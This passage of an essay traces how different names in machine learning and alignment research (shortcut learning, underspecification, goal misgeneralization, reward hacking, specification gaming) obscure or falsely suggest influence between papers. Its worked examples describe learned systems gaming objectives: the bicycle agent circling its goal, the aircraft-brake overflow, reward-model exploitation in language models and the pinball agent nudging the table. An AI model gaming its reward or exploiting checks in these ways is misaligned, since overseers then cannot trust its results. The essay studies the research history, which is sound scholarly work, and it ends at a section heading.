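The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 papers describe the same failure, of which 60 use only the name X, 30 use only Y and 10 use both. A search for X misses 30 of the papers, and a search for Y misses 60. Suppose also that the papers cite one another 500 times, as follows.

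| Citations between | Total | Kept by a search on X | Kept by a search on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers that use only X | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Two papers that use only Y | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two papers that use both names | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A paper with only X and a paper with both | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A paper with only Y and a paper with both | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A paper with only X and a paper with only Y | 40 | 0 | 0 |
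| All citations | 500 | 320 | 150 |

The search on X finds 70 per cent of the papers but only 64 per cent of the citations. The search on Y finds 40 per cent of the papers and 30 per cent of the citations. Neither search finds any of the 40 citations between papers that use only X and papers that use only Y. Those citations are the best evidence that people who used one name had read people who used the other.

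Overlaying the maps from the two searches does not restore those citations. The combined map has all 100 papers but only 460 citations, and the ten papers that use both names appear to be the only link between the two vocabularies, although other papers on both sides cite each other directly. To recover the missing 40 citations, the tracer has to know both names and merge the two lists of papers before looking up the citations.

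A second name also makes indirect links between papers harder to find. If a paper that uses only Y cites two papers that use only X, it links them by co-citation, but a search for X misses the citing paper. If a paper that uses only X and one that uses only Y cite the same old textbook, they share a reference, but neither search finds both papers.

The tracer can't tell from the results that papers are missing, because 70 relevant papers look like a successful search. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, describes the same problem in library databases, where someone who gets 300 results may not suspect that there are 10,500 records on the topic.

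The overlap between the two searches is a poor guide to how many papers both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The searches found 70 and 40 papers, with 10 in both, so the ecologists' simplest formula gives 70 × 40 / 10 = 280 papers, when there are only 100. The formula assumes that being in one catch doesn't affect the chance of being in the other. But an author who already has one name for a failure seldom uses a second, so few papers turn up in both searches and the estimate is too high.

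### How rarely two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people choose spontaneously in five areas related to computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20 per cent. A system that accepts only the designer's word for each thing would therefore fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many ordinary situations.

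An earlier paper by the same four researchers, in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983), explains how they collected such data. In one experiment, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for a typist who had to make 25 kinds of correction to a marked-up text, such as deleting a word or moving a paragraph. Two people used the same main verb for a correction only 8 per cent of the time. Each kind came up twice, and even a single person chose the same verb both times in only 34 per cent of cases.

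Expertise did not reduce the variety of words people chose. Three groups of eight people suggested index words for 188 recipes. If we count only the word each person considered most important for each recipe, the novices used 252 different words, the intermediate cooks 220, and the experts, who taught cooking classes, 303.

Longer descriptions worked much better than single words. In another experiment, students described common objects without naming them, using about eight words on average. Other people then guessed the object correctly about 80 per cent of the time. If the same is true of machine learning failures, a paper's description of a failure should identify it far more reliably than its name does.

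Professional searchers also choose different terms for the same question. Bates reports a study by Saracevic and Kantor (1988) in which experienced searchers turned the same questions into database queries. In 800 comparisons between pairs of searchers, the queries were identical in 1.5 per cent, and no more than a quarter of the terms overlapped in 56 per cent.

Bates also tried four wordings of a question about free speech on the internet in a search engine of the time, including "free speech" with "cyberspace" and "First Amendment" with "Web". The four lists of top ten results had no entry in common. This test is weaker than it looks, because results further down might have overlapped and "First Amendment" narrows the question to American law.

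It is unclear how much of this applies to research papers. The students made up their words on the spot, whereas researchers learn technical terms from the papers they read and have a reason to keep using them. Two specialists in the same subject probably choose the same term far more often than two typists do. But if they agree because they read the same papers, they may not agree with people who read different ones. In the constructed example, a search on the more common name misses 30 per cent of the papers, which is much lower than the failure rates that Furnas and colleagues report.

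### Forum posts, new names and ideas without a source

Someone who knows both names can still miss ideas that appeared outside journals and conferences. A forum post can propose a concept, cite earlier papers and influence later ones, but a citation index that doesn't cover the forum has no record of the post or its references. If B in the four-paper example were such a post, it would be missing from the chain A–B–C–D, just as it was when it used another name.

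Roytburg and Miller cite a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum for the distinction between outer and inner alignment, but their reference list gives the forum as the author. Someone who gathered citations by author would credit this one to the forum instead of the person who wrote the post.

A new name also splits an idea's history over time. Suppose that 50 papers a year use the name X in 2018, and that by 2022 only 10 do, while 60 use the name Y. Interest has grown from 50 papers a year to 70, or slightly fewer if some papers use both names, but someone who counts only X sees an 80 per cent fall, and someone who counts only Y sees a new idea spreading fast. The later papers may also cite whoever introduced Y instead of whoever introduced X, in which case the direct citations stop at the change of name too.

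Librarians have long dealt with renamed concepts. Bates describes an old cataloguing principle that required staff to re-index every record when a heading changed, and adds that libraries mostly ignored it. She proposes leaving the records alone and linking the old name to the new one in a central vocabulary, so that one change replaces 10,000. This works only after someone has recognised that the two names refer to the same concept.

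A second name can also split the citations of a single paper. The paper by Skalse and colleagues has "Hacking" in the title of one version and "Gaming" in the other, so an index that matches titles exactly will count the citations of each version separately.

*How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier work for concentrating on whole products such as articles and patents. A researcher who follows concepts instead has to recognise them, and if the only clue is a phrase, a change of phrase looks like the end of the concept.

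Citations also go missing when an idea becomes familiar. Few authors who mention overfitting cite the person who first described it, because readers already know what it is. Suppose that 40 of the first 50 papers to use an idea cite its source, and that ten years later 40 papers out of 400 do. Someone who traced the idea by counting citations would find no growth, although eight times as many papers now use it. The 360 papers without a citation could also include an independent discovery that would be hard to spot, since an author who worked the idea out alone and an author who considered it common knowledge would both leave the source out.

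### Gaps between whole literatures

Sometimes citations are missing because researchers in the two fields had no contact. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested, without running a new experiment, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve the disease. Together the articles supported a treatment that nobody before him had proposed, but neither citations nor other bibliographic clues connected the two groups.

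Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures mutually isolated if they do not cite each other and no other work cites them together. A small trial of 32 patients later supported the suggestion about fish oil. Swanson quotes its conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure".

The two groups of articles were about different things, so this was not a case of one idea with two names, and there was no lineage to lose. The case still matters for lineage tracing because a map would have shown two clusters with no links between them. The map would look the same for two unrelated subjects, two halves of one argument, or one failure discovered independently and given two names. Someone has to read the papers to tell which it is.

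Another line of research measures differences in language between fields. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) sorts papers from JSTOR, a large digital archive, into fields by the flow of citations. It then counts phrases in the full texts and uses information theory to estimate how efficiently one field could communicate with another.

A small invented case illustrates the principle. Suppose that one field says "shortcut" 90 per cent of the time and "gaming" 10 per cent, and another field does the reverse. In information theory, a word that a reader expects with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so rarer words take more bits to convey. For a reader from the same field, the average is

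$$0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per word.}$$

For a reader from the other field, it is

$$0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 3.00 \text{ bits per word.}$$

The same text takes the outsider more than six times as much effort. The smaller number divided by the larger, about 0.16, can serve as a measure of efficiency. It would be 1 if both fields used the words equally often.

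Vilhena and colleagues found that communication between fields becomes less efficient as they get further apart in the citation network, at a rate that depends on the field. Jargon divides the ecological sciences into many separate parts, while the social sciences are relatively integrated. The pattern is consistent with the idea that differences in language keep researchers from reading one another. It would also appear if fields with different subjects used different words and had little reason to cite each other, or if researchers stopped reading one another and their vocabularies gradually diverged.

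Such measures also can't show whether two terms name the same idea, which limits their use for tracing one. In the invented case, the efficiency is 0.16 whether or not "shortcut" and "gaming" mean the same thing. A count of phrases would also treat "alignment" as common ground between safety and ethics, even if the two fields use the word for different things.

### What studies of AI research have counted

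Roytburg and Miller built their network of 6,442 papers from co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive one another's work. They acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence between researchers who haven't collaborated. This is a serious gap when tracing an idea's origin, because people can borrow an idea without writing a paper with its author.

Their list of safety keywords includes "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law", but not "shortcut learning", "spurious correlation" or "underspecification". A paper on shortcuts could pass this stage only by using another listed phrase, such as "out-of-distribution". Even then, the language model that filtered the matches might well have excluded a paper on shortcuts in ordinary image classifiers, because it was told to keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics.

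Roytburg and Miller tested their filters. The keywords caught 90.67 per cent of 75 known safety papers and 80 per cent of 75 known ethics papers. But these papers came from the surveys that supplied the keywords, so the test gives little evidence of how well the keywords find papers with an unfamiliar vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller also checked 120 of the language model's decisions by hand and found close agreement. All 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so this check could not detect papers the keywords had missed.

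The divide Roytburg and Miller found between safety and ethics is real, but less stark than it appears from the 83.1 per cent of links that fall within a camp. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely.

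The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so this reliance on a few authors comes mostly from the general shape of the network and has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closer to measuring contact between ideas. It covers 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Some of the safety papers came from the websites of research labs and individual researchers, so the sample includes preprints, unlike Roytburg and Miller's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to check whether each paper refers to the other field at all. About 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers do not.

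It is hard to say whether those shares are high, because most papers have no reason to mention most other fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no comparison, such as how often safety papers refer to robotics. They describe having people check the model's scores for how deeply papers engage with the other field, but describe no such check of its yes-or-no answers about references. Agreement on the scores was moderate at first and improved after the human annotators saw the reasons the model generated and changed some of their own judgements.

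Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, but safety researchers treat it mainly as a loss of performance and ethics researchers as a threat to fairness. Both also worry about misspecified requirements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields which coexist without engaging may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them, but they do not count cases of this.

The two fields engage with each other least in technical work. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify as substantively bridging the fields, none addresses robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20 per cent of the papers that do not engage with the other field. Papers that bridge the fields are more often about values and governance than about the failures called shortcut learning and specification gaming.

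*AI Safety for Everyone*, an earlier review by the same two researchers (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covers peer-reviewed safety research up to November 2023. Gyevnar's surname appears there without its accent, so an index that matched names exactly would list him as two people. The researchers searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of published research, for papers with an AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life, such as "model" or "train". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, and screened the total down to 383.

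A paper on spurious correlations would turn up in this search if its abstract called a classifier "robust", but not if it said that the classifier "generalises well". The references of the 11 influential papers might then lead to it, but only if safety researchers had already noticed it. A paper that did turn up could still fail the screening, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded work whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. That rule is sensible for a review of safety research, but it removes much of the mainstream work that someone tracing an idea across communities would need, since a researcher can study the same failure only to make a classifier more accurate.

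The review also leaves out most preprints and all forum discussion, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out. Their categories also have vocabulary problems. The representative papers under "system misspecification" are about removing the influence of particular training data and retraining models quickly, so a reader looking there for specification gaming would not find it.

None of these three studies measures how often alignment research and mainstream machine learning cite each other. Two compare safety with ethics, and the third, the review, describes safety research alone. A direct measurement would have to select papers by the failure they describe, whatever they call it, and include forum posts by alignment researchers. It would also need a baseline, such as how often two mainstream groups working on the same failure cite each other, because papers on the same subject may seldom cite one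 another anyway.

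## When do different names make connected work look independent?

Different names hide a connection mainly from readers who rely on titles and key terms. Authors often credit one another in less prominent places, such as a related-work paragraph, a note in the reference list or the acknowledgements. Research on shortcut learning, underspecification and goal misgeneralization has many such links. But some are too weak to show that an idea passed from one group to another, and some of the work does seem to have started independently.

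### One paragraph on reward hacking

Geirhos and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 alignment agenda, for the term "reward hacking". The citation is in their paragraph on agents, one of four areas in which they look for shortcuts. In the next sentence, they cite Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs through variation and selection. In a note in their reference list, they describe the stories as anecdotes about "shortcut learning / reward hacking". The slash suggests they considered the two names roughly interchangeable, at least for agents.

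They therefore knew of alignment work on reward hacking when they wrote about shortcuts, and it would be wrong to call their work independent of it. But they did not get the idea of a shortcut from alignment research. Their introduction traces it to older work under other names, citing five sources that all predate *Concrete Problems*. The earliest is a 1911 book by Pfungst on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reacting to people's faces. The others are a 2009 paper on covariate shift, a 2011 paper on dataset bias, a 2012 paper on anti-causal learning, and a 2011 web essay on the "tank legend", a story about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather.

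One of the paper's examples was never in a citation index. In the early 1990s, Nicholas Rawlins told Felix Wichmann, who later co-wrote the paper, about rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. Wichmann confirmed the story with him by email in 2019. So Wichmann knew of a shortcut, though not by that name, more than twenty years before *Concrete Problems*.

Geirhos and colleagues cite the collection by Lehman and colleagues once more, outside the discussion of agents. There it is one of five works cited for the claim that most training data contain opportunities for shortcuts and that adding data rarely removes them. Its anecdotes about reward hacking help to support this general claim about shortcuts, but the claim does not depend on them.

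### What D'Amour and colleagues had read

The link between shortcut learning and underspecification is much closer. In their underspecification preprint, D'Amour and colleagues cite an earlier preprint of the shortcut paper by Geirhos and colleagues and discuss it as related work. They agree that many rules can pass an ordinary held-out test and that seemingly arbitrary training choices affect which rule a model learns. They offer their own experiments as further support, and add that models can learn different shortcuts even if only the random seed differs. The publication dates obscure this link. The journal version of the shortcut paper came out in November 2020, the same month as the preprint by D'Amour and colleagues, so it looks as if neither group could have used the other's paper.

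D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge work whose names have no word in common with "underspecification". A "Rashomon set" is a set of models that fit the data about equally well, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. "Predictive multiplicity" means that such models make conflicting predictions. They also cite a 2019 paper by McCoy, Min and Linzen whose subtitle, "large variability in generalization across models with similar test set performance", is practically a definition of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues call the phenomenon well documented and don't claim to have discovered it, but they say that earlier researchers had neglected what it means for models in use.

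The November 2020 version of D'Amour and colleagues' paper cites work on dermatology, genomics, kidney disease and gender bias, but no alignment research. It cites neither *Concrete Problems* nor *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* examines systems that learn to search for actions that serve an objective, and how developers can make sure that the learned objective matches the training objective even in new situations. A mismatch could go unnoticed if both objectives fit the training data, which is close to the problem D'Amour and colleagues describe.

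The underspecification paper is the best candidate here for convergent rediscovery. It doesn't cite the alignment work, and although some of its 40 authors may have heard of that work, their argument didn't need it. They compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, an idea any statistician would know. A citation map would still connect the paper to *Concrete Problems* in two steps, because it cites Geirhos and colleagues, who cite *Concrete Problems* for reward hacking. But reward hacking has little to do with why equally good models behave differently.

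### A summary in a newsletter

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who worked at DeepMind and was later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the connection soon afterwards when he summarised the underspecification paper in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest. That issue must have come out less than four months after the preprint, because it advertises scholarships for the academic year 2021/22 with a deadline of 14 February.

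Shah wrote that the problem "isn't particularly novel" but that he liked the explanation. Inner alignment is the question of whether the objective a system has learned matches the one its developers trained it on. Shah regarded concerns about it as mainly worries about underspecification, not about distribution shift in general. He therefore stated outright that the two vocabularies describe much the same worry, but a search of conference papers would not find his statement.

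He found the experiments on neural networks less convincing. The largest variation he quoted was a standard deviation of 0.024 in accuracy on damaged pictures, which he did not consider huge. His point is fair in absolute terms, but that figure is about an eighth of the average accuracy on those pictures. His point applies less well to the language models, whose gender associations varied widely between copies.

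The newsletter shows that at least one leading alignment researcher, Shah, had read D'Amour and colleagues' paper by early 2021. It is much weaker evidence that alignment researchers got the idea from the paper, because Shah recognised a problem he already knew about.

### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

Alignment researchers had by then given the failure several names of their own. In 2018 Leike and colleagues used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between what developers optimise a model for and what it appears to be optimising. In 2019 Vladimir Mikulik's AI Alignment Forum post *2-D Robustness* distinguished systems that stop acting capably in new situations from systems that still act capably but pursue a different objective. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, also on the forum, introduced the term "objective robustness" for what the second kind lacks.

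Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) then tested the idea in video games in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A revised version appeared at the ICML conference in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author. Langosco and colleagues thank Shah in the acknowledgements for proposing the new term. The 2021 version had warned that its distinction was recent and that a better one might replace it, but the revision kept the distinction and changed only the name.

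The forum's influence is well documented. Four of the 36 works that the 2021 version cites are Alignment Forum posts. The distinction comes from Mikulik's post and the name from one of Hubinger's. In another post, Hubinger suggested the maze in which the cheese is always in one corner. Matthew Barnett suggested in a post an environment where the agent earns reward for opening chests and needs keys to open them. After training with few keys, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Koch and colleagues credit these posts for both environments, which is far better evidence of influence than a citation in a list.

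### What changed between the two versions

The two versions have different links to mainstream machine learning.

| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the failure | Objective robustness failure | Goal misgeneralization |
| Word for a reward that training leaves open | "Unidentifiable" | "Underspecified" |
| Cites Geirhos and colleagues? | No | Yes, on two pages |
| Cites D'Amour and colleagues? | No | Yes, on one page |
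| Thanks Shah? | For guidance and feedback | Also for the name |

The 2021 version was written with some contact with research on shortcuts, though someone who read only that version might conclude otherwise. It discusses mainstream work on spurious correlations and says that models usually fail in new situations because they learn such correlations. It also uses the example of the cow on the beach and cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* for it, as Geirhos and colleagues do. The two papers share at least three more references, including *Concrete Problems*, so they were linked through shared sources before either cited the other.

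The term "unidentifiable" comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Observation alone may not identify the right goal, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Koch and colleagues argue that their agent faces a similar problem, because many reward functions fit its training experience. D'Amour and colleagues list "identifiability" among their keywords, so a search for that word might have connected the two papers at a time when a search for "underspecification" would not have.

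The coin experiments were already in the 2021 version, and Koch and colleagues name *Risks from Learned Optimization* as their main inspiration. A reader of only the 2022 version could make the opposite mistake and conclude that goal misgeneralization grew out of work on shortcuts and underspecification. The citations to that work added in 2022 show that Langosco and colleagues recognised the similarity by then, but they are poor evidence that the original experiments depended on it.

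Shah could have suggested the additions. The 2021 version cites a preprint from March of that year, so it came out after his newsletter. He had therefore linked underspecification to inner alignment before or while he was advising the project, yet the paper still appeared without citing D'Amour and colleagues.

David Krueger could also have suggested the citations. He was not an author of the 2021 version but joined for the next one. He had previously written a paper on generalization to new situations with Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, who co-wrote the shortcut paper. A map of co-authors would connect Langosco to Geirhos through Krueger and Jacobsen. Krueger therefore probably knew about shortcut learning, but this does not show that he added the citations, which could equally have come from a reviewer or another author.

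Page 8 of the 2022 version contains both vocabularies. There, Langosco and colleagues cite the papers on shortcuts, underspecification and dataset bias, the forum posts by Mikulik and Hubinger, and a 2016 entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky called *Optimization daemons*. The reference list, which gives the page of each citation, shows that they cite the underspecification paper only on page 8, so a reader who skipped that page would miss it.

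The choice of name also affects which work counts as first. Koch and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they gave the first explicit empirical demonstration of the failure. They limit the claim to objective robustness, which they study in agents, and within that limit it may well be right. But Shah and his co-authors later counted the husky classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization. If that is correct, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already demonstrated the failure in 2016, in a paper about explaining what classifiers do.

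### Two titles from one group of authors

By 2023, some of the people who had written about underspecification were working on language model alignment. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023) presented *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shift. Three of the ten authors, Eisenstein, D'Amour and Katherine Heller, had also worked on the 2020 paper. This overlap is the best evidence that the idea passed from one paper to the other.

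One study found that reward models which perform about equally well on familiar data can score a language model's new answers very differently. The random seed used in the reward models' pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, strongly influenced the language models later trained with those scores. Even picking the highest-scoring of several answers favoured those on which the reward models were more likely to disagree.

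In December 2023, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) covered much the same subject. According to its subtitle, ensembles of reward models, which combine the scores of several models, "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The two abstracts start with the same sentence and then differ mainly in terminology.

| | *Reward Model Underspecification* | *Helping or Herding?* |
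|---|---|---|
| Language model exploits errors in the reward model | Describes this without naming it | Calls it "reward hacking" |
| Underspecification | The main finding about reward models | A cause of overoptimization |
| Pretraining seeds | Strongly influence the resulting language models | Varying them makes better ensembles than varying only the seeds of later training |
| Ensembles | Can help | Help, but leave some reward hacking |

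All three authors named on the later paper also worked on the workshop paper, so the two almost certainly came from the same project. Both describe reward hacking, but a search for that term in titles and abstracts would find only the later paper. A search for "underspecification" would find both by their abstracts but only the workshop paper by its title. Someone who collected evidence on ensembles under each name could then count the two papers as independent confirmation of the same result. The shared first author should prevent this mistake, but only if the person compares the two lists.

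The new title differs in substance from the old one. Suppose three reward models each give a good answer a score of 6. A second answer exploits an error that only one model makes, and scores 9, 3 and 3. Its average is 5, so the ensemble correctly ranks the good answer higher. A third answer is badly padded, but all three models overrate long answers and give it 8. The ensemble ranks this padded answer above the good one, and adding more models with the same bias would not help.

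Underspecification would lead developers to expect errors that only one model makes, since equally good models differ in their faults. The bias towards length is shared, so it does not show up as a difference between models. *Helping or Herding?* reports several kinds of reward hacking that survive because every reward model in the ensemble makes similar errors. "Reward hacking" includes both kinds of error, so it suits the paper better than "underspecification". The abstract also treats underspecification as a cause of overoptimization, not as a synonym for it.

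### A claim of independent development

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a much broader claim of independence. In the introduction, Steinmann and colleagues list four names for one problem, the three in the title and "Clever Hans behaviour", and say that research under these names was "independently developed". (A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated although neither causes the other.) The paper cites examples of work under each name but gives no source for this claim of independence.

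Several papers link the names, which counts against treating the vocabularies as strictly parallel. Geirhos and colleagues, in writing about shortcuts, name the Clever Hans effect as an earlier term for related work. D'Amour and colleagues mention "spurious correlations" and "shortcut learning" in a single sentence, with a citation for each. Steinmann and colleagues base their definition of a shortcut on that of Geirhos and colleagues. They also explain that machine learning researchers took the name "Clever Hans" from animal psychology.

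These papers are unusually broad, though. Geirhos and colleagues set out to connect scattered research, and D'Amour and colleagues drew on many fields. Researchers proposing one method for removing one kind of shortcut have less reason to look for other names, and papers of that sort are far more common. A few broad papers can be linked even if much of the narrower work remains separate.

Steinmann and colleagues offer some evidence of separation. They compare seven earlier surveys, five about shortcuts, one about spurious correlations and one about confounders, and say that each covers only work under its own term. This supports their complaint that the field is fragmented, but a survey's author may know other work well and leave it out for lack of space. The description also doesn't fit the paper by Geirhos and colleagues well, because it brings together work under at least five names.

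In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues said they wanted to present "a unifying view" of shortcuts and that the research was fragmented into various communities. Four years later Steinmann and colleagues also called the research fragmented and said they were providing a general and unifying view for the first time. They can defend "first" because the earlier paper does not systematically cover methods for detecting and removing shortcuts, but a reader who took the claim literally would think nobody had tried to connect the names before.

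"Independently" may only mean that researchers built up separate methods and datasets under each name, which is plausible. To show independence in the stricter sense, someone would have to check whether the people who wrote the early papers under each name cited, thanked or worked with people who used the others. Until someone does that, "separately" is the safer word.

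## When do matching names make unconnected work look influenced?

Matching names are most misleading when someone attached the name long after the work came out. Alignment researchers have listed results from as early as 1983 as examples of "specification gaming", although the people who produced them were working on wargames, bicycles and aircraft brakes. Readers can also wrongly infer influence from a passing citation, an everyday use of a technical word, or a term that has gained a second meaning. But a name or a brief citation can still have some influence by drawing attention to a problem.

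### Old results under a new heading

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming, partly from existing lists. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the collection, gives the authors and original title of most examples and often credits whoever supplied them. More than twenty entries date from before 2016. The oldest, from 1983, is about Eurisko, a program that won a fleet-building competition two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules, such as by spending its budget on a very large number of defenceless, immobile ships. Someone who read the list as a history would conclude that research on specification gaming began with that entry.

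In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to the list, the program earned extra reward for progress towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to circle the goal in a stable loop. Randløv and Alstrøm used other terms for their work, writing of "shaping" and a "reinforcement function". Their abstract presents the bicycle as a problem they solved, not as a warning about badly chosen objectives.

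A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained some well-known "bugs" in shaping. They proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the change in a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state a number. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

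$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

These differences add up to zero around any loop. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, riding from 10 metres away to 6 metres away earns 4, and riding back loses 4. If the designer leaves out the penalty for riding back, the agent can earn 4 on every lap by riding in circles. The list also attributes to Ng and colleagues the example of a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible.

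Here the older and newer work share an idea as well as a label. Krakovna and colleagues warn that adding shaping rewards can change the best policy unless those rewards are "potential-based", which is the condition that Ng and colleagues proved. Reinforcement learning theory almost certainly influenced the post on specification gaming, which came two decades later. A reader who knew the soccer robot only from the list might assume the influence ran the other way.

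Other entries reached the list through researchers who study evolution inside computers. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked those researchers for stories of unexpected results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They sorted them into four groups, including "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging". A fitness function is the score that determines which candidates reproduce.

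In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. The simulator gave high scores for low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Evolution soon produced programs that applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over and the simulator recorded zero force. Feldt published the work as a study of how to generate diverse versions of software. Lehman and colleagues classify the anecdote as unintended debugging, and it also appears on the alignment list as an example of specification gaming.

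Feldt's experiment influenced later research in another field. It led to theories about using evolution to test software, which researchers later recognised as important early contributions to "search-based software engineering". Someone who started from the alignment list would miss that research and instead find a connection that other people made about twenty years after the experiment.

Feldt also co-wrote the 2018 collection, as did Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures from 1994 were supposed to walk but grew tall and fell over to gain speed. They presumably accepted the new headings for their results, which is evidence of how they saw the results in 2018 and weaker evidence of how they saw them in the 1990s.

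The credits in the list can also help establish the order of events. An anonymous contributor used the list's submission form to add PolyWorld, a 1994 simulation in which one species lived largely by producing young and eating them. The contributor evidently already knew the term "specification gaming" and recognised an old case that fitted it, so the entry is not evidence that PolyWorld helped shape the idea.

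### One X-ray study under three names

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues openly relabel older work, writing that one can interpret published failures of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. Their examples include the husky and skin-lesion classifiers and a controversial attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces, which they do not endorse. Critics had suggested that the people labelled "non-criminal" were smiling, so Shah and colleagues give the misgeneralized goal as detecting smiles.

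They also include a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, whose title refers to the "variable generalization performance" of a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues had already used this study as a leading example of a shortcut. The model could identify a scan's hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the model's goal was to predict the hospital.

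All three descriptions are compatible, but anyone adding up the published evidence for shortcut learning and for goal misgeneralization would count this study twice. Zech and colleagues could not have drawn on either of the later papers. Both papers cite the study as an illustration, so the citations do not show that it gave them their central idea.

The new label also adds less than it seems to. Shah and colleagues list "image feature detection" as the retained ability for all four image classifiers, but almost any working image classifier has that ability.

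Shah and colleagues are more cautious about InstructGPT, which they call only a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained this language model with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had contained few harmful requests, it might have learned to be informative regardless of harm, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's authors, who guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy.

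The table sets the original subjects, mostly as the titles give them, against the later labels.

| Case | Original subject or wording | Later labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle that circles its goal, 1998 | "Shaping" and the "reinforcement function" | Specification gaming |
| Soccer robot that vibrates against the ball, 1999 | "Bugs" in reward shaping | Specification gaming |
| Aircraft brakes with a force of zero, 1998 | Diverse versions of software | Unintended debugging; specification gaming |
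| Networks that ignore the food in front of them, 2015 | Learning new skills without forgetting old ones | Misspecified fitness function; specification gaming |
| X-ray classifier that recognises hospitals, 2018 | Variable generalization performance | Shortcut learning; goal misgeneralization |
| Agent that nudges a pinball table, 2019 | "Clever Hans predictors" | Specification gaming |

The networks in the fourth row show that a search for one label can miss relevant examples. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted the networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The experimenters always presented food and poison alternately, so evolution found networks that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. This strategy stopped working once the experimenters randomised the order. It was therefore a shortcut, but a search for "shortcut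 learning" would not lead to either of the collections that retell the example.

The pinball example moved between the two vocabularies in the other direction. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who reported it, put "Clever Hans" in their title, a name used for shortcuts. The agent moved the table so that the ball repeatedly triggered a high-scoring switch, and the compilers of the list classed this as specification gaming.

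### Two papers that cite one agenda

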